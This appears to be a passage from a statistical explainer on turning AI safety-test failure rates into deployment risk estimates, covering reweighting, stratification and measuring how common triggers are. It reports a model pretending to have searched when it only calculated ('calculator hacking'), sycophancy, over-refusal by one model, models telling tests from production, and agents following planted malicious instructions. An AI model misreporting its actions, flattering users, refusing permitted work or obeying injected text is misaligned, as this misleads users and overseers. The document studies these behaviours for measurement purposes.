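The classifier's output c(x) is the estimated probability that prompt x came from deployment. If the training data contain N_p deployment prompts and N_q test prompts, Bayes' rule implies that the odds for an ideal classifier are

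c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = (N_p / N_q) × p(x) / q(x)

Rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = (N_q / N_p) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) gives this formula for samples of equal size, where the first factor is 1. With 10,000 deployment prompts and the 1,000 test prompts from the example, an ideal classifier would assign an ordinary prompt a 98% probability of coming from deployment. The odds are 49 to 1, and multiplying by 1,000/10,000 gives a weight of 4.9. The classifier would assign 40% to a mild prompt, for a weight of 0.067, and about 2% to a high-pressure prompt, for a weight of 0.002. These weights match those in the table, and the tester did not have to define the three types of prompt to get them.

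The weights are very sensitive to small errors when c(x) is close to 1. If the classifier gives ordinary prompts a 99% probability of being ordinary instead of 98%, it classifies them just as accurately, but their weight doubles to 9.9. At 99.9%, the weight is about 100. The classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the weights.

The method fails when the two sources are almost perfectly separable. Choi and colleagues explain why with two bell curves, one centered at m and the other at −m, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true ratio of the two densities at a point x is e^(2mx), so the correct slope for a logistic classifier, the standard type for this purpose, is 2m. If m is 5 and the tester has 10,000 samples from each curve, the chance that no sample crosses the midpoint is over 99%. When none does, any classifier that splits the data at the midpoint is perfectly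 accurate on those samples, and a steeper slope always fits slightly better. Training therefore pushes the slope toward infinity instead of stopping at the correct value of 10. To prevent this, the tester needs samples from the region between the curves, but the total number she must collect to get any there grows exponentially with m².

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, it appeared once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is the average natural logarithm of the weight over deployment traffic, exceeded about 20 nats. In the range they tested, an exponential increase in sample size produced only a linear decrease in error. Even with exact weights, importance sampling generally needs a sample size of about e raised to the divergence, according to a result by Chatterjee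 and Diaconis that Owen cites. For 20 nats, that is roughly 485 million. The divergence for the three types in the example is only about 1.5 nats, because the types ignore nearly everything that distinguishes one prompt from another.

Safety tests may well be on the wrong side of this limit. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own activity came from a test or from production. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production records. If a tester used this classification as her only feature, then for the group at 98.9%, the 1.1% of test runs classified as production would each get a weight of 86 (94.62% divided by 1.1%), and all the others would get 0.05. A thousand runs would have an effective sample size of about 12. For a group at 100%, calculating the weight for runs classified as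 production would require dividing by zero. The comparison probably overstates how separable the prompts are, because GPT-5.2 saw the complete records, including the responses. Challenging Prompts should be harder to distinguish from deployment traffic because they come from it.

Several methods reduce the problem without removing it. Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two sources, train a classifier on each neighboring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios. Neighboring datasets are similar enough that the classifier can't separate them perfectly. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier is trained on one pair of datasets but then used to estimate ratios for prompts unlike those in that pair, which can cause large errors. Rhodes and colleagues had raised the same concern but found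 no harm from it in their experiments. Choi and colleagues instead map both sources into a shared space where they lie closer together. They tested this on synthetic data and images of handwritten characters, which is weak evidence that it would work on chatbot conversations.

A tester can also give the classifier fewer features, for example only the topic, the length of the conversation and whether a tool has failed, leaving out the wording of the prompt. The two sources then overlap more and the weights become stable. But the estimate is right only if prompts that match on those features have the same average failure rate in the test and in deployment.

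A developer with thousands of real prompts to train a classifier on may not need one, because the developer could run the new model on those prompts directly, as Williams and colleagues do. Reweighting makes more sense when responses are expensive to produce or grade, as with long agent tasks, or when an outside researcher has a published description of the traffic but not the prompts.

### Limiting large weights

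A common response to unstable weights is to clip them, replacing every weight above a cap with the cap itself. This reduces the influence of any one prompt but biases the estimate. Sugiyama and colleagues discuss a gentler alternative for training statistical models, which is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 makes all the weights equal, 1 leaves them unchanged, and 0.5 takes their square roots. The table applies both methods to the three-type example, in which the true rate is 0.23%.

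| Weights | Average estimate | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.23% | 0.22 | 209 |
| Cap of 1, divided by n | 0.15% | 0.05 | 243 |
| Cap of 1, self-normalized | 0.68% | 0.23 | 243 |
| Square roots, self-normalized | 2.0% | 0.27 | 294 |
| None | 16.5% | 1.1 | 1,000 |

The effective sample size measures only the loss of precision from unequal weights. It rises as the weights become more equal, so it is highest for the raw rate, which is the worst estimate in the table. A tester who chose a cap to maximize it would get the raw rate of 16.5% again.

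Clipping can still be worthwhile. With a cap of 1 and division by n, the estimate is a third too low on average but varies much less from test to test, so its typical total error is about 0.09 points, compared with 0.22 for the full weights. But the cap reduces the weight of failures on ordinary prompts, which the test measures least well. If the failure rate on those prompts were 1% instead of 0.1%, the true deployment rate would be 1.1% and the clipped estimate would average only 0.33%. With self-normalization, the same cap triples the estimate and doesn't reduce the standard error. The estimate moves back toward the raw rate because cutting the weight of ordinary prompts gives the pressured prompts a larger share of the total. A report of a clipped estimate should state the cap, the normalization method, and how much the result changes under other caps.

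Changing the test is better than changing the weights. Owen describes defensive mixtures, in which a fixed share α of the sample comes straight from p and the rest from the distorted distribution. For a safety test, this means adding a random sample of deployment prompts to the hard ones. If q_hard is the distribution of the hard prompts, the weight becomes

w(x) = p(x) / [α p(x) + (1 − α) q_hard(x)]

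which can never exceed 1/α. If a tenth of the test comes from deployment traffic, no weight is greater than 10. The random sample also guarantees overlap with the traffic it came from. The weights are still no easier to estimate, and the random share must be large enough to contain some failures, which for a failure rate of 0.1% means several thousand prompts.

### Invented scenarios

Unlike the types in the three-type example, a long prompt almost never occurs twice, so testers cannot count how often a particular one, real or invented, appears in deployment. For real prompts, they can at least sample from the traffic and train a classifier. For an invented scenario, p(x) and q(x) may both lack a clear value. A team that writes fifty scenarios has not drawn them at random from anything, so there may be no fact about how likely it was to write a given one. The scenario as written may also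 have no chance of occurring in deployment, in which case its weight would be zero and its results would add nothing to the estimate.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 52% of the time on OpenAI's simulated message board. Real agents will never encounter that particular board, so weighting the result requires deciding what kind of real task it represents. Suppose that 1 in 10 million agent tasks involves a board full of malicious instructions, while 1 in 1,000 involves a malicious instruction somewhere in the text that the agent reads. The 52% adds about 5 failures per 100 million tasks to the deployment rate under the narrow description and about 52,000 under the broad one, which is 10,000 times as many. The broad description is more likely to match something in real traffic, but the 52% failure rate is much less likely to hold across everything it covers.

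Further tests can help settle the choice. The broad description is defensible if the failure rate stays near 50% when designers change the site, the wording and the kind of request. If the rate falls sharply after small changes, the result applies only to something close to the original board. Weighting whole categories of prompts, as Yu and colleagues do, requires the same judgment about which situations belong together. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling likely failures from real conversations and then correcting for the skew. That would avoid the problem, because every prompt would come from actual traffic and the testers would know the probability of selecting it.

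## How can failure rates be combined with trigger prevalence?

A company can count the conversations in which a search tool broke, even though nobody can say how often users will send one exact message about it. Stratification sorts contexts into strata and uses such counts to estimate each stratum's share, p_k, in the formula for the deployment rate. Tests provide the failure rate within each stratum, m_k.

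### The stratified estimate

If a tester runs n_k prompts from stratum k and the model misbehaves on f_k of them, the estimated deployment rate is

R̂ = Σ p_k × (f_k / n_k)

This is importance weighting with one weight per stratum. Stratum k makes up n_k/n of a test with n prompts, so each of its prompts gets a weight of p_k divided by n_k/n, and the weighted mean of the failures is the same sum. All 500 high-pressure prompts in the three-type example therefore had a weight of 0.002. The tester doesn't need to know how common any single prompt is, but the prompts she picks for a stratum must cause failures about as often, on average, as the real contexts in that stratum do.

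If that condition holds, the shares are correct and the prompts are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(R̂) = Σ p_k² m_k (1 − m_k) / n_k

and its square root is the standard error. Because the shares are squared, the variance from high-pressure prompts, which are 0.1% of traffic, counts at one-millionth of its size. The variance from ordinary prompts, at 97.9% of traffic, counts almost in full.

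### Dividing a testing budget

Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimizes this variance for a fixed number of prompts. It gives each stratum prompts in proportion to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its outcomes:

n_k = n × p_k s_k / Σ p_j s_j, where s_k = √(m_k (1 − m_k))

The table compares four ways of dividing 1,000 prompts in the three-type example, where the true rate is 0.23%.

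| Allocation | High pressure | Mild pressure | Ordinary | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0.22 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.17 |
| Proportional to traffic | 1 | 20 | 979 | 0.15 |
| Neyman | 13 | 122 | 865 | 0.11 |

Neyman allocation halves the original standard error without any extra prompts, but the error is still half the rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the rate would take about 25,000 prompts, compared with 44,000 drawn at random from traffic.

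The rule is designed only to make the overall estimate precise. Thirteen high-pressure prompts are too few to compare two models under pressure or to discover a new kind of failure, which are the main purposes of hard tests. A tester who also wants to do these things can set a minimum sample size for every stratum. In the example, a minimum of 200 raises the standard error of the overall estimate only from 0.11 to 0.13 points. The best allocation also depends on cost. If a run in one stratum costs four times as much as a run elsewhere, that stratum gets half as many runs, relative to the others, as it would if costs were equal.

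Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure, so the tester has to guess them from an earlier model, a pilot or automatic scores. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) uses a grader model's confidence to make this guess. Its guarantees hold even if that confidence is badly calibrated, as long as every stratum gets some of the sample, so a bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't invalidate it. If the tester in the example guessed that the model fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary prompts when the true figure is 1 in 1,000, she would test 391 ordinary prompts instead of 865. The standard error would be 0.16 points, still lower than in the original test.

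Pilots can cause a worse error when they find no failures in a stratum. If 50 ordinary prompts produce none, their estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns no more prompts to that stratum. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes an adaptive method that avoids this. For each stratum, it draws a plausible standard deviation from the range consistent with the results so far, then tests wherever another result would reduce the variance most. A stratum with few results has a wide range, so it keeps getting prompts until the range narrows.

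The savings depend on how much the strata differ. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used the method to estimate a model's score on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Approximate Neyman allocation reduced the average squared error to about 84% of that from uniform random sampling, while equal and proportional allocation reduced it only to about 91%. In the three-type example, Neyman allocation reduces it to 56%. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail outcome hardly changes between a failure rate of 30% and one of 50%, but it is 14 times as high at 30% as at 0.1%. Neyman allocation should therefore help more in safety tests, where the strata are very unequal, than in knowledge tests.

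*AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, gives an example with two strata in which Neyman allocation saves 24% of the labeling budget. That figure assumes an overall error rate of 8%. But the strata make up 10% and 90% of the data and have error rates of 20% and 5%, so the overall rate is 6.5% and the saving is only about 8%. Checking that the strata's weighted error rates add up to the overall rate catches mistakes of this kind.

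### A stratum for everything else

Testers tend to define strata by the triggers they know about. No list of triggers is complete, so one stratum has to hold all the traffic that no listed trigger covers. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the model never fails on that traffic.

"Calculator hacking" in OpenAI's models shows why that assumption is unsafe. Williams and colleagues use this term for cases where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had performed a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 did it in production at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns, more than twice its rate for graphic violence. A list of triggers written before GPT-5.1 would probably not have included a little arithmetic in a conversation where the model had a browser. A random sample of 10,000 turns from GPT-5.4's traffic would have had a 97% chance of containing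 at least one case.

Someone would still have had to recognize calculator hacking. A grader instructed to look for known misbehaviors can miss a new one, so Williams and colleagues also run an automated audit that looks for unfamiliar kinds. They report that this audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

Prompts for the residual stratum have to come from real traffic, because nobody can write scenarios around triggers they haven't thought of. By the 3/n rule, a stratum with 97.9% of traffic needs about 29,000 replies without a failure to lower the upper limit on its contribution to the deployment rate to 0.01 percentage points.

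Triggers can also occur together, and strata must not overlap. Suppose a tool breaks in 1% of conversations, a user makes threats in 0.5%, and both happen in 0.1%. The model misbehaves in 5% of conversations with only a broken tool, 2% of those with only threats, and 30% of those with both. Sorting them into three separate strata gives

0.9% × 5% + 0.4% × 2% + 0.1% × 30% = 0.083%

Suppose a tester measured each trigger's average failure rate in real traffic, multiplied it by that trigger's prevalence, and added the two products. She would double-count conversations that contain both triggers and get 0.113%. If she instead measured failure rates in scenarios with only one trigger each, then multiplied them by each trigger's full prevalence and added the results, she would get 0.06%, because she would miss the combination of triggers, which has the highest failure rate.

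### From refusal rates to exposure

The calculation that Yu and colleagues propose for harmful requests is a simple stratified estimate, with categories of request as the strata:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × in-the-wild prevalence

The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, including the two categories discussed earlier.

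| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15% |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% |

Haiku refused sexual and violent requests at similar rates, but its estimated exposure is almost ten times as high for sexual content because sexual requests are much more common. These figures come from the paper's appendix; a summary table in the main text appears to swap the refusal rates and results for the two categories. The table lists violence with a refusal rate of 80.6% and a calibrated frequency of 1.15%, but at a prevalence of 0.79% the formula would give 0.15%.

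The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the case illustrates the method but provides little evidence about the risk from current models.

Adding up categories can reverse the ranking of models, although Yu and colleagues write that the conversion preserves it. The ranking is sure to hold only within a category, where every model's rate gets the same multiplier. Across these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests on average and the smaller Llama 3 model from Meta refused 82.9%. Opus still has the higher total calibrated frequency, 2.0% against 1.4%, because it refused fewer of the sexual requests. A developer choosing between the two on the unweighted average would pick Opus, the model with more estimated exposure.

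The estimates are less certain than they look. All 20 published refusal rates for self-harm are consistent with a test of 90 prompts, in which case Haiku's 97.8% would mean it failed to refuse two. The 95% interval for the share of prompts not refused would then be about 0.3% to 8%, and the calibrated frequency could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 4 per 100,000. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the benchmark's prompts are rewordings of one another.

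The two factors in the formula also measure different things. Zeng and colleagues score a response as 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous or evasive answer, and 0 for assistance. Only a score of 1 counts toward the refusal rate, so the formula treats evasive answers as failures. The WildChat prevalence is the share of content that an automated moderation tool flagged, which can include requests that a model may properly answer, such as one for a violent scene in a novel. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score under this formula. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 came close to that extreme on biology prompts. It refused more often than any other model tested but was barely better than chance at refusing the right requests.

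The sum also has no residual stratum for requests outside the categories it covers, which are 4 of the 16 broad categories in AIR-Bench. The omitted requests include those for advice on regulated subjects such as medicine, law and finance, which Zeng and colleagues found models were less likely to refuse. These requests may well be more common than those in all four categories combined.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they aim to show how much prevalence can change the interpretation of a benchmark, not to produce precise estimates. The choice of sample matters, since the same moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but 2.9% in the collection described in *ShareChat* (2025). Halving every prevalence would halve every estimate without changing how the categories rank.

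### When test prompts are harder than natural ones

Multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by a category's prevalence assumes that the benchmark's prompts are as likely to cause failures as the ones people send in that category in real use. Stratification corrects for having too many prompts from a category, but not for choosing unusually hard ones within it.

In a hypothetical example, 2% of real requests fall into some category. Users make most of these requests plainly but sometimes insist after a refusal.

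| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share of natural requests in the category | Share of benchmark prompts in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| Insistent | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| **Whole category** | | **2.9% fail** | **16.2% fail** |

The category actually adds 2% × 2.9% = 0.058 percentage points to the deployment rate, but the benchmark implies 2% × 16.2% = 0.324 points, which is 5.6 times too high. A larger benchmark with the same mix of prompts would not fix this. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error on the 16.2% would be under 0.4 points, but the benchmark would still overestimate the category's failure rate in deployment.

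If the tester knows how many natural requests are insistent, she can split the category in two. Plain requests then contribute 1.8% × 1% = 0.018% and insistent ones 0.2% × 20% = 0.04%, which gives the correct total of 0.058%. The same problem can recur within the new groups, and each split leaves fewer prompts per group and another share to estimate. Where logs are available, it is better to test the model on a random sample of the real conversations that belong to the category. Where logs are scarce, even a couple of hundred natural prompts would reveal an error as large as the one in this example.

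OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are deliberately selected in this way, because earlier models failed on all of them. The paired rates for GPT-5.4 therefore allow a rough check of the formula. The middle column shows the model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts multiplied by the category's prevalence in WildChat, and the next column shows the production rate that Williams and colleagues observed.

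| Category | Formula, per 100,000 | Observed, per 100,000 turns | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 397 | 110.2 | 3.6× too high |
| Harassment | 147 | 63.4 | 2.3× too high |
| Violence | 134 | 13.7 | 9.7× too high |
| Hate | 8.0 | 39.0 | 4.9× too low |
| Self-harm | 0.65 | 3.7 | 5.7× too low |

Including prevalence improves the ranking of the five categories. The formula's estimates have a rank correlation of 0.9 with production rates, compared with 0.5 for the test rates alone, although five categories are too few to put much weight on the difference. The estimated rates are typically off by a factor of nearly five. The check also puts the method at a disadvantage, because WildChat's conversations are from 2023 and 2024 and the moderation tool's categories do not exactly match OpenAI's policies.

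Hard prompts could explain the three estimates that are too high, but not the two that are too low. If 140 of every 100,000 turns involved hate, as in WildChat, GPT-5.4 would have had to fail on 28% of them to produce the observed rate, but it failed on only 5.7% of prompts chosen for their difficulty. Perhaps hateful requests are more common in ChatGPT than in WildChat, or the moderation tool misses many of them. Some hateful replies may also come in conversations that would not look hateful beforehand, and such conversations belong in the residual stratum.

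Benchmark prompts can also be easier to refuse than natural ones. Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that widely used safety datasets rely on overtly alarming wording, which makes their harmful requests easier to refuse than real attackers' requests. Zeng and colleagues also wrote prompts with clearly risky intent, but then reworded them in ways meant to make refusal less likely, so the net effect on Haiku's refusal rates is hard to guess.

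Ordinary phrasing can affect a model's failure rate as much as deliberate disguise. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that one version of OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, was much more likely to comply with harmful requests when they included a harmless formatting instruction. Users often add such instructions, but standard safety tests usually present the harmful request alone, so a test of that kind would have understated this model's failure rate on natural requests.

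### Adding severity

Exposure gives a mildly offensive joke the same weight as instructions for a serious crime. Yu and colleagues therefore also propose a broader formula for expected harm, which multiplies the benchmark failure rate by a composite prevalence and by severity. The composite prevalence covers every step from a request to actual harm, including how often people make such requests and how often a failure has consequences.

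Yu and colleagues illustrate this with copyright claims against a service that handles 3.65 million queries a year. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright prompts in a jailbreak test, about 1% of WildChat queries match well-known jailbreaks, and roughly 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit. With a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year. They present this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, partly because they lacked a figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright and used the prevalence of all jailbreaks instead.

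The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can dominate. If the awards are roughly lognormal, with the spread Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average would be about $400,000 and the expected cost about 13 times as high.

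## How is the frequency of triggering contexts measured?

A hard test can show how often a model flatters people who ask for praise, but finding out how often people ask requires counting real conversations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, skips this count and applies a test result directly to real use. In 18.78% of the test responses, the model passed a pass-or-fail check while scoring high for sycophancy. The paper applies this share to chatbots with hundreds of millions of monthly users and estimates that they give tens of millions of such replies a day. That estimate would be right only if real users sent the same mix of prompts as the test, in which two of the seven categories center on a wish for validation.

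### Defining a trigger so that it can be counted

A countable trigger depends only on what the model receives, not on what it does next. "Conversations in which the model gave in to a false claim" is useless as a stratum because its conditional misbehavior rate is 100% by definition. "Conversations in which the user made a false claim" works, because the model can respond well or badly. These rules would do for four common triggers:

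| Trigger | Rule for counting it | Who or what applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The user asserts as fact something that a reference source contradicts | Grader with access to the source |
| Request for praise | The user presents their own work or plan and asks for approval | Grader |
| Empty tool result | A tool call times out, returns an error or returns no content | Software, from the logs |
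| Impossible coding task | No change that the instructions allow would meet the stated requirements | Engineers, or a model whose verdicts they check |

The rule for tools is the easiest to apply, since software can read the result from a log. It still needs care, because a search that correctly finds nothing also returns no content. Impossible coding tasks are the hardest to count. Neither a model's failure to finish a task nor its claim to have finished proves whether the task was possible. Somebody has to establish independently that no honest solution exists, which can take longer than the original task.

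*Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, lists cues that researchers have planted in prompts to test for sycophancy: the user states a preference, refers to an earlier belief, includes a wrong answer in the question, or disputes the model's first reply. All of these are visible in the user's messages, but the last also depends on the model. A model that never disagrees with users gives them little to dispute, so a count of disputes from one model's traffic may not hold for the next model.

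*Sweet Talkers* cites a finding by Kim and Khashabi that models are more prone to sycophancy when a challenge is phrased as conversational feedback than as an evaluation task. A rule that covered both phrasings would therefore mix contexts with different failure rates. The same rule should decide which test prompts belong to the stratum, because otherwise the failure rate and the prevalence would describe different sets of contexts.

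Some published studies measure both triggers and outcomes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Four of their ratings cover the user's vulnerability, attachment to the model, reliance on it, and treatment of it as an authority. Anthropic's summary of the research gives "I can't get through my day without you" as a sign of reliance. Other ratings cover the model's reply. For example, a conversation is rated severe for "reality distortion potential" if the model confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

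About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, and this figure is the frequency of a triggering context. The 0.076% figure for severe reality distortion potential is already a rate of misbehavior, so multiplying it by a failure rate from a test with delusional users would count the failure twice.

The unit counted, whether messages or conversations, has to suit the trigger. OpenAI notes in a post on sensitive conversations that signs of risk can be "spread across messages", so a grader that reads one message at a time will miss some of them. A grader that reads the whole conversation can find them, but it measures a share of conversations, which has to be combined with a failure rate per conversation.

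### Production logs and public chat logs

A developer's production logs are the best source for most triggers because they are recent, cover the developer's actual users, and record tool calls. But outsiders can't read them, and the developer's staff often can't either. Sharma and colleagues, for example, had language models rate the conversations and worked from the ratings and summaries of groups of similar conversations. Logs can also leave out some users, as the sample behind OpenAI's production rates did.

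WildChat, the public collection of conversations that supplied the prevalences for Yu and colleagues' exposure estimates, is the main alternative for outsiders. Zhao and colleagues built it by offering free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users didn't need an account but had to agree to have their chats published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the service collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

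WildChat's users are not a random sample of chatbot users. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China, and only 53% of turns are in English. Zhao and colleagues suspect that most users were connected to the IT world, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make on a site that required registration. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening prompts asked for help with writing and only 7% were about code, although Zhao and colleagues had expected many coding questions from these users. Sharma and colleagues estimated that software development made up about 40% of use on Claude.ai. A trigger that occurs in 1% of coding conversations would therefore have a prevalence of 0.07% in WildChat and 0.4% on Claude.ai.

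WildChat conversations are also short. In a sample of about 100,000, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 67% had at most two user turns and 3% were a single greeting. They judged WildChat a loose but useful proxy for ordinary ChatGPT conversations and a much weaker one for work with tools, which the collection largely lacks. Counts of failed tools or impossible tasks in WildChat could be near zero because of when and how the data were collected.

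A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes in daily conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use develops over time, attributes much of this to activity that is not really conversation and uses only data from before September 2024. One of its filtering steps removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses. Without such a step, a few automated accounts could determine how common a trigger appears to be.

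The rate is very different in other public collections. The moderation tool that flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat flagged only 3.08% when Zhao and colleagues ran it on a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. That collection comes from a public demo and the Chatbot Arena site, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). In ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share, the tool flagged 0.16%. The highest rate is about 38 times the lowest, even though the same tool produced all three.

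Excluding conversations also changes the denominator. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts, removed immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 from the rest. These exclusions are reasonable for studying unnoticed failures in ordinary use, but they can distort estimates of how common a context is in the original traffic. If they removed a fifth of the conversations, a context found in 5% of the remainder could make up as little as 4% of the original traffic. The measured prevalence of jailbreaks would be close to zero because adversarial transcripts were removed.

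User complaints are a poorer source because nobody knows how many conversations they were drawn from. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) used word lists to count themes such as excessive validation in users' reports about ChatGPT, and it cautions that its counts do not measure true prevalence. Such reports can help researchers decide which triggers to look for.

### Published figures

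Outsiders without access to production logs can get rates from developers' usage studies, which draw on those logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of ChatGPT's users and messages. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. The December 2025 figures below come from Sharma and colleagues' study. The rates for attachment and reliance come from The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news report on that study.

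| Context | Frequency | Unit and denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for personal guidance ("Should I…?") | About 6% | Claude.ai conversations, filtered for unique users, March–April 2026 |
| Pushing back against the model's guidance | 21% for relationships, 15% on average in other domains | Guidance conversations in the same sample |
| Possible heightened attachment to the model | 0.15% of users, 0.03% of messages | ChatGPT users active in a given week; ChatGPT messages, October 2025 |
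| Severe attachment to the model | 1 in 1,200 | Claude.ai conversations, December 2025 |
| Severe reliance on the model | 1 in 2,500 | Claude.ai conversations, December 2025 |
| Severe vulnerability | 1 in 300 | Claude.ai conversations, December 2025 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users, 0.01% of messages | ChatGPT users active in a given week; ChatGPT messages, October 2025 |

The two attachment figures cannot be used to compare ChatGPT with Claude because they have different units and because "possible heightened" attachment is a looser standard than "severe". OpenAI's share of users is five times its share of messages because a user counts if any message in the week qualifies. The share of messages is the closer match to a deployment rate per turn. OpenAI's categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

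Anthropic's 6% figure is unusual because it gives every user equal weight, however often they talk to Claude. The company sampled 1 million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000, of which 37,657 sought guidance. If heavy users seek guidance in a larger or smaller share of their conversations than other users do, the share across all conversations will differ from 6%.

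Combining Anthropic's figures gives a rough estimate of how often users push back on Claude's guidance, which is one trigger of sycophancy. Relationships make up 12% of guidance conversations, which puts the average pushback rate across all guidance conversations at about 16%. Guidance conversations with pushback are then about 0.9% of the sample. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Users presumably also dispute answers about history, code and other topics, but the study did not count those cases.

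Neither company's figures in the table cover how often users state false beliefs or ask for praise, or how often agents encounter failed tools or impossible tasks. Sheahan and Carroll give no frequency for failed tools or impossible tasks either. Software development accounts for 40% of Claude.ai conversations, but that figure doesn't measure what share of them involve a task that nobody could complete. A developer with agent logs could count tool errors fairly easily, but the resulting rate would depend heavily on whether it was calculated per tool call, turn or task.

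### Correcting for grader error

Most of these figures come from automated graders, which miss some real cases and flag some false ones. On WildChat, Zhao and colleagues compared the moderation tool with another classifier, Detoxify. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns as toxic, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. In manual checks, most turns flagged by just one tool were toxic, so each tool missed many cases.

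If the tester knows how often a grader makes each kind of error, she can correct the count. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. If the true prevalence is π, the grader flags

flagged share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the true cases it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for π gives

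π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct surveys that rely on imperfect medical tests. In a study of chatbot conversations, Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their grader's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. This doesn't establish how accurate their "1 in 300" figure is, because a grader that rated many moderate cases as severe could still meet this standard. They also report that their initial screen kept almost 90% of conversations with any moderate or severe rating. If severe vulnerability passed the screen at the same rate, correcting for the loss would raise the estimated prevalence to about 1 in 270.

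The second study has all the numbers the formula needs. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth has received research funding from it. The audit covers 20,000 randomly selected conversations with users who had agreed to share their data for research. Half are from September 2025 and half from December.

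A language model screened each session four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash has a separate safety classifier that shows users a banner with crisis resources. Clinicians reviewed the sessions that the language model flagged but the classifier missed, and checked whether Ash itself had offered crisis resources.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
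| Readings that had to flag a session | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Sessions flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed risk, no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

Stamatis and colleagues raised the threshold in December because the September rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing.

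All three missed cases involved self-injury rather than suicide risk. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting a person but didn't recommend a hotline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user but didn't mention resources, though it had provided them a week earlier and did so again three days later.

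The study's headline failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged sessions. That denominator includes 264 sessions in which clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 sessions with confirmed risk, all of which the safety classifier had missed, the failure rate was 3.75%. If all 456 sessions that the classifier caught also involved real risk, the rate for the whole product would be 3 in 536, or 0.56%. Any of these three could be called the failure rate, although the highest is ten times the lowest.

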